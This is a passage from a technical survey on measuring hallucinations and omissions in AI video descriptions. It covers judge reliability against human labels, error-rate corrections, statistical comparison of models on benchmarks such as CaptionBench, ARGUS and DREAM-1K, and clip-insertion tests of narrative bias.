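Recall also gives half credit for true details that are not in the reference, but it counts no more of these details than the number of reference claims the description missed. Gao and colleagues found that without this limit, a model could raise its recall by adding correct but redundant details. The final reward weights precision at 70% and recall at 30%, with a penalty for excessive length.

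To test the rubric, the researchers trained Qwen3-VL 30B in two stages, first on descriptions written by Gemini 3.0 Pro and then with reinforcement learning. The table compares different rewards for the second stage. Its last two columns show results from VCapsBench, the test that uses fixed questions to score a finished description.

| Training | DREAM-1K precision | DREAM-1K recall | DREAM-1K F1 | Wrong answers | Questions covered |
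|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 31.4% | 38.8% | 34.7% | 16.8% | 77.5% |
| One overall score per description | 36.5% | 38.4% | 37.4% | 15.7% | 77.3% |
| Claims, with full credit for every true claim | 42.0% | 36.0% | 38.8% | 16.6% | 78.0% |
| Full CuRe rubric | 48.2% | 36.3% | 41.4% | 13.8% | 78.6% |

The full rubric had the best result in every column except recall on DREAM-1K. DREAM-1K counts only events that the reference supports, and the rubric gives more credit for claims that match a reference, so part of the large rise in precision may come from choosing more typical details rather than from making fewer false statements. The share of wrong answers on VCapsBench is better evidence of accuracy, and it fell by three percentage points from the first stage.

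These figures show that the rubric is useful for training, but they are only indirect evidence that its individual verdicts are right. During training, Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the references instead of people, so a detail earned full credit only if Gemini's reference included it. The video judge was Qwen3-VL 235B, a larger model from the same family as the one being trained, and the two may make some of the same mistakes. Running such a large model on every claim also takes a lot of computation, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

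CuRe can weight categories of claim differently, but it treats all matches within a category alike. *OACap* (October 2026) weights reference facts by importance when it measures coverage. It also computes a round-trip score by generating a new video from the description, describing that video and checking how much of the original meaning remains. This score needs no human reference, but a correct detail can be lost if the video generator fails to draw it.

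## Checking automatic judges against people

Most of the newer automatic scores depend on a judge's verdicts about individual claims, sentences or events. A judge that misses many errors will make a model look more accurate than it is. The most direct way to find out how often a judge misses errors is to have people label some of the same claims.

### Labelling a sample

The sample should be chosen at random from the descriptions that the judge will score, and should include some from every model in the test. People should decide whether each claim is true without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name. A second person should label at least part of the sample independently, because disagreement between people limits how closely any judge can match them.

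Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, give a good example of blind labelling. Two outside annotators judged 1,200 short statements about 400 videos without seeing any model output, and the statements for each video were shuffled. They agreed on 98.2% of the statements, with a kappa of 0.96. They also checked the frames that each model received and found the evidence against 90–92% of the false statements. Without that check, a judge could be marked wrong for missing something that was never in its input. Agreement would probably be lower for claims taken from long descriptions.

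As with human reviewers, raw agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. If people mark 10% of claims as false, a judge that marks every claim true agrees with them 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

Kappa doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes, so evaluators should also report two other figures:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of false claims that the judge flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of true claims that the judge accepts.

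Omissions need their own pair of figures, based on whether the judge notices when a description leaves out an event. If a judge has more than two possible verdicts, each needs checking separately.

### Evidence for text judges

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, checked text judges that decided whether a long description of a photograph supported, contradicted or left out each claim in a human reference. On 347 decisions, three judges reached kappas of 0.89 to 0.92 against human labels, compared with 0.94 between the human annotators. "Contradicted" was the hardest verdict for all three, with F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.90.

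These figures measure how well the judges compared two texts, so the researchers also had volunteers check some verdicts against the photographs. Of 150 sentences labelled as contradicted, 139 conflicted with the image, eight were ambiguous, and three were correct and the reference was wrong. The judges had a relatively easy task because a detail missing from the reference did not count as a contradiction, whereas ARGUS counts such details as hallucinations.

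For ARGUS, Rawal and colleagues asked 26 graduate students to watch the videos and record whether they agreed with the label that the judge, GPT-4o, had given each sentence. On average, they agreed with 91.26% of the labels in a clip. Chance agreement is probably not a serious problem, since kappa would still be about 0.83 if the judge had flagged half of the sentences. A bigger problem is that the students saw GPT-4o's labels before making their own judgments, which may have made them more likely to agree.

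In most of the disagreements, the judge called a sentence a hallucination but the students considered it true. These cases accounted for 8 of the roughly 9 percentage points of disagreement, and most involved visual details, which a human reference can easily leave out. Sentences that the judge accepted but the students considered hallucinations accounted for only 0.8 points. If the students were right, the judge overstated the share of hallucinated sentences by about 7 points.

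Rawal and colleagues also repeated the scoring with four other judges, partly because GPT-4o was one of the models under test. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 with the ranking from GPT-4o's scores. This is reassuring about the overall order, but the models ranged from one with 256 million parameters to GPT-4o itself. Judges could agree about such large differences and still disagree about models that are close together.

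*LF-VideoQA* (November 2026) compared judges on individual verdicts instead of rankings. Three judges labeled the same answers to questions about films, marking whether each answer asserted, contradicted or omitted each claim on a list. Across 27,875 verdicts per judge, kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.71 to 0.78 and was highest between two versions of GPT-5.6. The two additional judges cost $13 to run, so this is a cheap way to check whether results depend on the choice of judge.

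However, the paper did not compare the judges' verdicts with people's. The claims on the lists also came from an automatic process. When two people checked 494 of them, both considered only 80.4% factually supported. Judges can agree perfectly that an answer omits a claim even if the claim is wrong.

### Evidence for video judges

Video judges have done much worse. For CaptionBench, Khedia and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro list the defects in each description, then tested whether the number of defects could separate the overviews that reviewers had accepted from those they had rejected. The AUC was 0.558 (95% interval 0.519 to 0.597), only slightly better than guessing.

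The test was somewhat unfair to the judge. The judge's count covered both the timeline and the overview, while the human verdict covered only the overview. Some of the human verdicts may also have been wrong, and nobody repeated them independently to check. For both reasons, even a good judge would have had an AUC below 1.

A second comparison avoids some of these problems. Gemini compared its list of defects with the annotator's corrections to check whether the annotator had missed anything, and Kimi K3 did the same for 130 descriptions. The kappa between the two models' answers was only 0.25, so at least one of them must often have been wrong. The researchers used neither model's output in their verdicts.

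Each judge also found the fewest defects in descriptions from its own model family:

| Judge | Defects per description from its own family | Defects per description from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.19 | 1.64–2.48, depending on the model |
| Kimi K3 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

Gemini's result may be partly due to length. Its timelines had a median of 141 words, compared with 224 across all models, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But human reviewers rejected 41.5% of Gemini's overviews, the highest share among the five models it judged. The simplest explanation is that a judge tends to miss the same things as a closely related model. If both mistake a camera movement for balls rolling forward, the judge won't correct the error. A preference for familiar wording could have the same effect, and these data can't separate the two explanations.

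### Small changes to the question

A judge's verdicts can also depend heavily on how the question is presented. In *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, Kumar (2026) tried several ways of checking 40 claims about an animated film, each with a timestamp so the checker could look at the corresponding frame. Fourteen of the claims answered questions with a false premise, such as what colour the car is in a film that has no car.

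The simplest approach was to show a vision-language model the frame and ask whether the frame supported the claim. The model flagged none of the 40 claims. It accepted the claim that a nonexistent car was blue, and the reasons it gave mostly repeated the claims.

Kumar then split the task in two. The vision model described the frame without seeing the claim, and a language model decided whether the description supported the claim. With a strict prompt, the language model flagged all 40 claims, in one case because the description said "squirrel character" where the claim said "squirrel". With a more lenient prompt that allowed paraphrases, it flagged none. The lenient prompt therefore had a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%. The strict prompt had the reverse, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that contained only false claims.

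The best version replaced the language model with a small model trained to recognise entailment. It flagged 11 of the 14 claims about false premises and none of the 19 claims that answered ordinary factual questions. Kumar found that the other three claims about false premises were evasive but true.

This was a very small test with small, older models, and some of its figures conflict. One table gives a flag rate of 68% for the entailment model, while the breakdown by question type gives 12 of 40, or 30%. The same vision model wrote the descriptions the claims came from and the descriptions used to check them, so if it mistook a rabbit for a squirrel both times, the false claim would pass. The result is useful mainly as a warning to test a judge's exact prompt on both true and false claims.

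### Testing a judge on realistic errors

Weng and Huang found that a judge's score also depends on which false statements the test includes. Their judges watched a video and chose between a true statement and a false one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the kitchen clip, a true statement might be "When the phone lights up, the kettle is on the stove." The researchers used two kinds of false statement:

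- **A denied event:** "The phone never lights up."
- **A changed detail:** "When the phone lights up, the kettle is in the sink."

InternVL3.5-38B chose correctly 86.5% of the time when the false statement denied an event. Without the video, it still scored 74.6%, so it could mostly tell from the wording which statement was false. Real errors rarely take this form. Of 100 wrong answers from another video model, 73 got a detail wrong and only three denied the event.

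Choosing a judge by its score on denied events, the easier test, led to a worse choice. The judge that did best on denied events was right about changed details only 54.1% of the time, compared with 63.0% for judges chosen on changed details. Judges were also used to pick the best of five answers by another model. Always taking the first answer gave an accuracy of 44.0%. The judge chosen on denied events raised this to about 48%, and the one chosen on changed details raised it to about 53%.

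Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before answering does not reliably improve its accuracy. In an artificial task with hidden objects, where the frames showed every move, written reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-32B's success rate from 9% to 100%. In natural videos, it lowered the same model's accuracy on denied events by 23.5 points. The model often failed to find the event and concluded that it had never happened.

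Planted errors are still useful for finding specific weaknesses in a judge, but the main test should use errors that the models under evaluation made.

### Why text judges look more reliable

The results for text and video judges do not really conflict, because the two kinds of judge do very different tasks. A text judge compares a claim with somebody's written account of what happened, whereas a video judge has to find the event in the video and interpret it before making the comparison.

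In Weng and Huang's artificial task, four models that saw the frames and answered immediately got both videos in a pair right only 2–9% of the time. All four scored 100% when the researchers replaced the frames with a written record of where everything was after each move. A written list of the moves alone raised the scores only to 10–12.5%, so the models' main difficulty was working out the consequences of each move.

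The high kappas for text judges also come from judging one claim at a time, whereas the CaptionBench AUC compares the number of defects in a long description with a single accept-or-reject decision. A video judge that checks claims individually might do better than the AUC suggests, but when VidOmni-Bench tested models sentence by sentence, even the best one missed most of the errors.

Text judges can also agree with each other and be wrong. If the reference description leaves out a clock on the kitchen wall, five judges that rely on it may all call the clock a hallucination. Their agreement shows that the score doesn't depend much on which judge is used, but a person has to watch the video to check whether the score is right.

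A text judge is the better choice if good references exist, with people checking a sample of its verdicts against the video. A video judge can help with claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts, as long as its developers have measured its sensitivity and specificity on similar claims.

### Correcting a measured error rate

Once people have labelled a sample, evaluators can use it to correct the judge's figures. Suppose a judge checks 10,000 claims and flags 1,600 of them, a measured hallucination rate of 16%. People then label a random 300 of the claims without seeing the verdicts:

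| Human label | Judge flagged | Judge accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| True | 12 | 228 | 240 |

The judge's sensitivity is 36 out of 60, or 60%. Its specificity is 228 out of 240, or 95%. The flagged claims are a mixture of false claims that it caught and true claims that it wrongly rejected. If $h$ is the real hallucination rate, $f$ the share of claims flagged, $s$ the sensitivity and $t$ the specificity, then

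$$f = hs + (1-h)(1-t)$$

Solving for $h$ gives

$$h = \frac{f + t - 1}{s + t - 1} = \frac{0.16 + 0.95 - 1}{0.60 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.11}{0.55} = 0.20$$

The corrected rate is 20%, so the judge had made the model look better than it was. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for evaluations of language models.

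A judge that misses errors can still overstate the error rate. If only 5% of the claims were false, the same judge would flag 7.75%, because its false alarms would outnumber the errors it missed. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true error rate is about 11%. The judge also makes models look more alike. If two models had true error rates of 10% and 30%, their measured rates would be 10.5% and 21.5%, which reduces the gap from 20 points to 11.

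The corrected rate needs a margin of error that reflects both the size of the labelled sample and the number of claims the judge checked. In this example, the variance formula from Lee and colleagues gives a margin of about 6 points either way, treating the claims as independent. The human labels alone give the same 20% rate with a margin of only 4.5 points. The correction is less precise because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores how common false claims were in the sample.

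PPI++, another method, uses that information too. It starts with the human rate in the sample and adjusts it according to the difference between the judge's flag rates for all the claims and for the sample. Here it would reduce the margin to about 3.7 points. PPI++ is therefore the better choice for a random sample from the descriptions under test. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when the labels come from an earlier test with a different share of false claims. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased in that case, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

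### When models need separate corrections

That condition often fails when a judge scores several models. For example, two models may both make false claims 20% of the time, but the judge may miss more errors by the model from its own family.

| | Unrelated model | Model from the judge's family |
|---|---|---|
| Real hallucination rate | 20% | 20% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 60% | 40% |
| Judge's specificity | 95% | 95% |
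| Measured rate | 16% | 12% |
| Corrected with labels from the unrelated model only | 20% | 12.7% |
| Corrected with separate labels for each model | 20% | 20% |

Correcting both models' scores with the same set of human labels makes the comparison worse. The judge's bias toward its own model family created a false gap of 4 points, and the shared correction widened it to more than 7.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem with real judges of text answers. On a set of biology questions, a shared correction reversed the difference between two models, and its confidence interval wrongly suggested that the result was clear. Fiedler measured the judges' quality with Youden's $J$ (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is also the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. $J$ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are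 unrelated to the truth.

| Judge | $J$ on Gemma 3 12B's answers | $J$ on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The Gemma judge was much worse at assessing answers from the Gemma model than answers from other models. Mistral Large had almost as large a gap, so Gemma's answers were probably harder to judge for some reason other than own-family bias. Choosing a judge from an unrelated family is sensible, but people still need to label a sample of each model's answers.

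A low $J$ also makes the correction unstable because the formula divides by it. Kumar's strict and lenient prompts both had a $J$ of 0, which makes correction impossible. In VidOmni-Bench, the averages for the best checker imply a $J$ of roughly 0.2. At that value, a 2-point sampling error in the flag rate becomes a 10-point error in the corrected rate. Finding another judge or relying on the human labels is usually better than correcting the results of such a weak judge.

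Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for every model and the difference in $J$ between models, each with a confidence interval. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the models need separate corrections. If it includes zero, a shared correction may still be wrong, especially when the sample is small or the two models' scores are close.

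## Comparing models

Reviewers in CaptionBench accepted 72.7% of the overviews by Qwen3.8-Max and 58.7% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro. After allowing for the number of comparisons they made, the researchers could not say with confidence that Qwen3.8-Max was better. Some of the 14-point gap could come from the settings, the annotators or chance.

### Giving every model the same task

In a fair comparison, all the models describe the same clips with the same prompt and the same number of frames. ARGUS came close, with one default prompt and generally 16 frames per video. In a check on 50 videos, Rawal and colleagues found that rewording the prompt changed the average hallucination cost of four open models by at most 2.2 points. The number of frames could matter more, since going from 2 frames to 64 lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's hallucination cost by about 10%.

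Giving every model the same number of frames can still be unfair, because a limit of 16 holds back a model that can use hundreds. *CapRiCorn-1K* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead followed each model's official settings where these existed and otherwise used as many frames as the model could take. An equal number of frames is better for comparing the models themselves, but *CapRiCorn-1K*'s approach is closer to what a customer would get.

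Researchers who use models through their providers' services often have to accept the providers' settings for video input. In CaptionBench, every model received the same prompt, but these settings led to a twelvefold spread in input, from 211 tokens per second of video for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 2,596 for Kimi K3. Token counts are only a rough guide to how much visual information a model receives, since models divide images differently. Kimi K3 also used nine times as many tokens as Muse Spark 1.2, but reviewers accepted almost the same share of the two models' overviews.

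Khedia and colleagues list several other differences that they could not remove:

- The Qwen3.8 services had a 6 MB file limit, so the two Qwen models received re-encoded copies of 24 and 35 clips.
- If an output had the wrong format, the researchers asked again and included the error message. Kimi K3 got another attempt on 55 clips, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark 1.2 needed none.
- Ten companies served the open model Qwen3.8-27B, and its descriptions went to annotators later than the others.

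Reasoning effort is another setting to report. In *CodeCap-Bench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), models describe videos by writing computer programs that redraw them. Raising GPT-6 Sol's effort from medium to extra high increased its score for preserved detail from 47.5 to 63.3 out of 100, and its average cost from $0.32 to $1.41. Many score gaps between different models in the same test were smaller than this 15.8-point gain.

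### Pairing the clips

Some clips are harder than others, so it helps to compare two models clip by clip. Suppose reviewers accept 70 of 100 descriptions by model A and 60 of 100 by model B. They accept both descriptions for 55 clips, neither for 25, only A's for 15, and only B's for 5.

McNemar's test ignores the 80 clips on which the models had the same result. If a fair coin decided each of the other 20, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur 4.1% of the time. If the two models had described unrelated sets of clips, a gap at least as large as 70% to 60% would arise by chance about 14% of the time. *Video-Index* (2026) applies McNemar's test to a model's answers with and without the video. It uses the exact coin-toss calculation when the results differ on fewer than 25 items, and an approximation otherwise.

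Khedia and colleagues used a paired bootstrap. They drew 172 clips at random, with repeats allowed, from the 172 that had verdicts for all six models, and calculated the gap between two models. They repeated this 20,000 times and used the spread of the results to get an interval for the gap. Pairing made little difference because the models tended to fail on different clips, and all six failed on only two. The final interval for the gap between Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B extends about 14 points either way, compared with about 15 without pairing.

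Testing many pairs creates another problem. Six models make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level would be

$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$$

Comparing six models in pairs takes 15 tests. If the models are equally accurate and each test uses a 5% threshold, the chance of finding at least one false difference is far above 5%, though lower than it would be for independent tests because the pairs share models. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives each of the 15 a threshold of 0.33%. Comparing all 23 models in ARGUS would take 253 tests. A team that picks two candidates before seeing any results makes only one comparison, so it needs no correction.

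### Results from 2025 and August 2026

In the 2025 ARGUS results, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest hallucination cost of the 23 models, 41%, and an omission cost near 60%. These costs come from a formula and are not percentages of false sentences. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had hallucination costs of about 44%, the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro had 48%, and InternVL2 4B had the highest, 80%. In three of four families of open models, larger versions generally had lower hallucination and omission costs.

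CaptionBench is more useful for choosing a model now because it tested the models of August 2026. A description is critical if at least one window was almost entirely rewritten.

| Model | Overviews accepted | 95% interval | Windows accepted | Critical descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 72.7% | 65.4–79.2% | 80.7% | 5.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.1% | 64.8–78.7% | 68.4% | 16.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 71.5% | 64.1–78.1% | 73.7% | 9.9% |
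| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 69.8% | 62.3–76.5% | 71.6% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 51.0–66.2% | 65.0% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.1% | 46.3–61.7% | 64.3% | 14.0% |

Only 4 of the 15 differences between models in accepted overviews remained significant after the Bonferroni correction, and each was between Qwen3.8-27B and one of the top four models. The results therefore provide almost no evidence for how the top four rank against each other.

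The gap between Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro is borderline. Its corrected interval, −1.2 to 28.5 points, narrowly includes zero, but the corrected interval excluded zero when the researchers added a seventh model, which left 165 shared clips. The uncorrected interval, adjusted for annotators and clips, was 3.7 to 23.3 points. A team that had planned only this comparison could have used that interval and concluded that Qwen3.8-Max was better.

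Two models may differ in accuracy even when the gap between their scores is not statistically significant. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B scored less than five points apart, but the data are compatible with Gemini being anywhere from 11 points worse to 20 points better.

Muse Spark 1.2 had the second-highest share of accepted overviews but also the highest share of critical descriptions. That share was clearly higher than Qwen3.8-Max's, but its interval (11.1–22.7%) overlaps heavily with Qwen3.8-27B's (9.1–20.0%), so its ranking below that model is uncertain.

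The result also depends on how one measures severity. When Khedia and colleagues ranked the models by the overall share of text that annotators changed, the order was the same as for critical descriptions, except that Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro swapped places. Annotators changed 2.9% of Muse Spark's text, the second-lowest share, and 10.6% of Gemini's, the highest. Muse Spark's errors were concentrated in a few windows that needed almost complete rewriting. Gemini wrote the shortest descriptions, and annotators often had to add to them. Both metrics are based on edits, so neither measures which model's errors would do more harm.

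### Similar scores, different errors

The next table compares the errors in the timelines of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B. For each type of error, it gives the share of each model's descriptions with at least one such error.

| Type of error | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Important omission | 23.9% | 19.3% |
| Wrong segmentation | 18.1% | 6.8% |
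| Camera or shot misread as an event | 14.9% | 12.5% |
| Unsupported inference | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| Wrong order or timing | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Khedia and colleagues call the two profiles "nearly opposite". Qwen3.8-27B got more facts wrong but was better at dividing a video into events. The other four differences are all below five points and could easily be due to chance.

Even the two large differences need some caution, because 15 pairs of models and six types of error give 90 possible comparisons. By a rough calculation that ignores pairing, neither difference would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 90. Both are probably real, since that correction is strict, but a team choosing between these models should check them on its own clips.

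The choice of model could also depend on the type of footage. On clips shot from a tripod, reviewers rejected 26.3% of Qwen3.8-27B's overviews and 43.6% of Gemini's. On handheld clips, they rejected 52.4% of Qwen's and 46.8% of Gemini's. Each figure comes from only about 60 descriptions, and a language model inferred the camera type from text alone.

*CapRiCorn-1K* has stronger evidence of this kind, showing that the ranking of models can change with video length. Its annotators listed about 36 key points for each of 1,000 videos, and a text judge checked which ones each description got right. In videos of up to two minutes, the small open model AVoCaDO got 43.7% right, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro at 40.9%. In videos of eight to ten minutes, AVoCaDO fell to 12.9%, while Gemini got 42.2%.

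### The models of autumn 2026

The DREAM-1K results from November 2026 include scores for prose descriptions by GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. As of early December, nobody seems to have published such scores for the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2.

*CodeCap-Bench* has the most comparable results for other recent models. Its 323 videos show app interfaces, 2D games, charts and animations, and average 19 seconds. GPT-6 Astra's programs for redrawing the videos preserved 73.2% of the annotated detail, compared with 58.8% for Claude Opus 5. Every model was better at static detail than at movement, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 80.7% on static detail and 68.6% on movement. Redrawing graphics in code is a different skill from describing real-world footage in prose, so this ranking may not carry over to written descriptions.

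Tang and colleagues also ran a small test in which three models described 100 videos in prose and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered questions using only the descriptions. It got 78.3% right with descriptions by Qwen3.8-Max, 73.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol's and 72.6% with Opus 5's, compared with 84.0% when it watched the videos. The percentages imply 106 questions, so Qwen3.8-Max led Opus 5 by only six. The test doesn't count invented details unless they lead to a wrong answer.

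Larger comparisons of recent models tend not to test description. *OmniCompass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models on answering questions and on finding when and where something appears. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest overall on the main track.

### Do models that invent less omit more?

ARGUS found that models that hallucinated more usually omitted more as well, with a correlation of 0.65 between the two measures across its 23 models. A cautious model could avoid hallucinations by writing less, but that would tend to produce the opposite pattern, in which models with few hallucinations have many omissions.

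Models that hallucinated more also tended to omit more, most likely because the models varied greatly in ability and better ones made fewer errors of both kinds. The scoring may have added to the correlation. If a judge fails to recognise a correct sentence because of its wording, the sentence counts as a hallucination and the matching line of the reference counts as an omission. Exceptions included a version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video that had few hallucinations but very many omissions.

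CaptionBench also found no trade-off between factual errors and omissions. Across its six models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.02 in the timelines and 0.71 in the overviews. But six models are too few to settle the question, since a correlation of −0.02 from six points is compatible with true values from about −0.8 to 0.8.

*OmniCapBench*, from October 2026, does report "a stark precision-recall trade-off". Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.1% for precision and 43.8% for recall when describing people and objects, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.1% and 51.5%. The paper's scores for its six proprietary models show that the pattern depends on what the models are describing:

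| Content | Correlation between precision and recall |
|---|---|
| People and objects | −0.84 |
| Scenes | −0.17 |
| Short stretches of action | 0.88 |

A negative correlation here indicates a trade-off. This may be because a model can include more or fewer details of someone's clothing, whereas describing an action well depends more on understanding it. Six is again a very small number of models, and the models filled in structured records instead of writing prose.

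*OmniFysics-Captioner Technical Report* (2026) provides some evidence that descriptions can cover more without being less reliable. A text judge used each model's descriptions to answer 8,000 multiple-choice questions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions, 42.6% of the answers were correct and 53.9% were "not mentioned", which leaves 3.5% wrong. For GPT-4o, the figures were 26.2%, 71.3% and 2.5%. Gemini's descriptions led to more wrong answers in total, but these were a slightly smaller share of the questions the descriptions addressed (7.6%, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o).

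Which of two models leaves out more can depend on the test. In results from Gao and colleagues, Seed 2.0 Pro covered 50.8% of the events in DREAM-1K, compared with 39.3% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but on VCapsBench, Gemini covered 83.1% of the questions and Seed 70.7%.

On balance, the evidence suggests that ability matters more than caution when models differ greatly in ability, and that trade-offs can appear when their abilities are similar.

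### How rejected text creates a false trade-off

CaptionBench's rejected windows seemed to show a trade-off, but it disappeared across all windows. A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose annotators check 1,000 windows and reject every window with a factual error or an omission. The two errors are unrelated:

| | Omission | No omission |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 20 | 180 |
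| No factual error | 80 | 720 |

Omissions affect 10% of the windows with a factual error and 10% of those without one, so the correlation is zero. Excluding the 720 accepted windows changes the correlation to −0.85. Of the remaining, rejected windows, 10% of those with a factual error still have an omission, but all 80 of those without a factual error have one, because otherwise the annotators would have accepted them.

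Statisticians call this collider bias, and Joseph Berkson described a version of it in hospital data in 1946. The effect was weaker in CaptionBench (−0.52) because annotators also rejected some windows that had neither a factual error nor an omission, for other reasons such as camera errors.

Including the accepted windows removes most of the problem. However, CaptionBench has no error labels for accepted text, so the calculation treats all of it as free of both kinds of error. If some accepted windows do contain errors, treating them as error-free would raise the correlation and could hide a mild trade-off.

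### Which benchmarks cover both errors

In 2025, Rawal and colleagues wrote that they knew of no benchmark that systematically measured both hallucination and omission in free description. That claim is clearly out of date now, and it was debatable even then because DREAM-1K had reported precision and recall for events since 2024.

| Benchmark | Both errors? | Clips | Footage | Language | Reference | Newest models tested |
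|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM-1K (2024) | Yes | 1,000, average 9 seconds | Films, animation, stock and online video | English | Written by people | GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| ARGUS (2025) | Yes, and the order of events | 500, average 26 seconds | Stock, YouTube and first-person video | English | Written or corrected by people | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro |
| *CapRiCorn-1K* (June 2026) | Omissions, and errors about listed points | 1,000, from 15 seconds to 10 minutes | Online videos in eight genres | English | Key points chosen by people | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
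| CaptionBench (October 2026) | Yes, by type | 196, median 10 seconds | Stock, household and uploaded video | English | Corrections by people | Six models from August 2026 |
| *OmniCapBench* (October 2026) | Yes, but for structured records | 786, up to 5 minutes | Online video in 20 categories | English | Built by models, with human checks | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-Omni |

*BodyCam-VQA* (2026), a more specialised test, scores factual accuracy and completeness separately for footage from body-worn cameras. People check accuracy, and two text judges score completeness.

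Existing benchmarks have specific gaps, and the largest is in long videos. Chen and colleagues list seven earlier description benchmarks with average clip lengths of 9 to 51 seconds and no clip longer than 163 seconds. *CapRiCorn-1K* includes videos of up to ten minutes, but it would miss an invented event unrelated to its key points. Kim and colleagues collected human labels for videos of up to 90 minutes, but these mark false sentences and not omissions. No benchmark in the table tests descriptions in a language other than English.

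## Testing what makes models invent or omit events

Suppose a model wrongly writes that the woman in the kitchen clip pours a cup of tea. The sampled frames may have missed what she did next, or the model may have added the tea because people usually make tea after boiling a kettle. Both causes lower precision by the same amount, so an average score doesn't show which one is responsible. To find out, researchers can change one thing about the video, keep the rest the same and check whether the errors change.

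*NOAH* (November 2025) tests one suspected cause, which it calls the narrative prior: a model's tendency to write a coherent story even where the video doesn't support one. This tendency could lead a model to invent an event that links two scenes, or to omit an event that doesn't fit the story. In the paper's examples, a model invented a transition between two scenes in a resort commercial and omitted a noise meter from its description of a vacuum cleaner commercial.

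### Inserting a clip from another video

The researchers took 1,000 videos from ActivityNet-Captions, a collection with descriptions of the separate events in each video, and inserted clips from other videos into them. They used CLIP to rank the candidate clips by visual similarity to the target video, and chose the most similar, the median and the least similar. They made one version with each clip at the start, one with it in the middle and one with it at the end, which gave nine versions of every video and 9,000 composites. The inserted clips were between 12.5% and 50% as long as the target video, so that frame sampling would not skip them.

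Models then described the composites, which averaged 199 seconds and about six events. A text judge, GPT-4o, compared the events in each description with the reference events. The paper reports five rates:

- **Caption hallucination rate:** the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated event.
- **Caption omission rate:** the share of descriptions that leave out at least one event.
- **Event hallucination rate:** the share of a description's events that are hallucinated, averaged over all descriptions.
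- **Event omission rate:** the share of the original video's events that a description leaves out, averaged in the same way.
- **Inserted event omission rate:** the same calculation for events in the inserted clip.

Suppose the reference for the kitchen clip lists six events: the woman enters, fills a kettle, puts it on the stove, reads a message and runs out, and the kettle boils over. Someone then appends a clip of a man washing a car. A model writes, "A woman enters a kitchen, fills a kettle, puts it on the stove and pours a cup of tea. Then she washes a car."

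| Rate | Events counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event hallucination | The tea and the woman washing a car, out of five events in the description | 40% |
| Event omission | The message, the exit and the boiling over, out of six original events | 50% |
| Inserted event omission | None, out of one inserted event | 0% |

The description also adds one to the count for each of the two caption-level rates.

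The inserted event omission rate is 0% here, even though the description never mentions the man, because the judge's instructions classify an event with the wrong person in it as a hallucination and not an omission. The instructions also count an event as present only if the text conveys its action and agent, so a judge could decide otherwise. The metric can therefore miss cases where a model merges two scenes into one story, which is the error a narrative prior should produce.

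### Results on the composites

The table shows six of the 15 models, all of them old by now.

| Model | Descriptions with a hallucinated event | Hallucinated events | Descriptions with an omitted event | Original events omitted | Inserted events omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.2% | 9.7% | 56.8% | 15.3% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 13.6% | 86.4% | 26.3% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 73.6% | 22.3% | 83.2% | 20.2% | 33.0% |
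| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 70.5% | 24.7% | 93.5% | 39.3% | 34.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 70.9% | 27.8% | 97.9% | 48.3% | 43.8% |
| Video-LLaVA 7B | 76.6% | 52.4% | 99.9% | 78.2% | 85.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate in every column. Twelve of the 13 open models omitted something in more than 92% of their descriptions.

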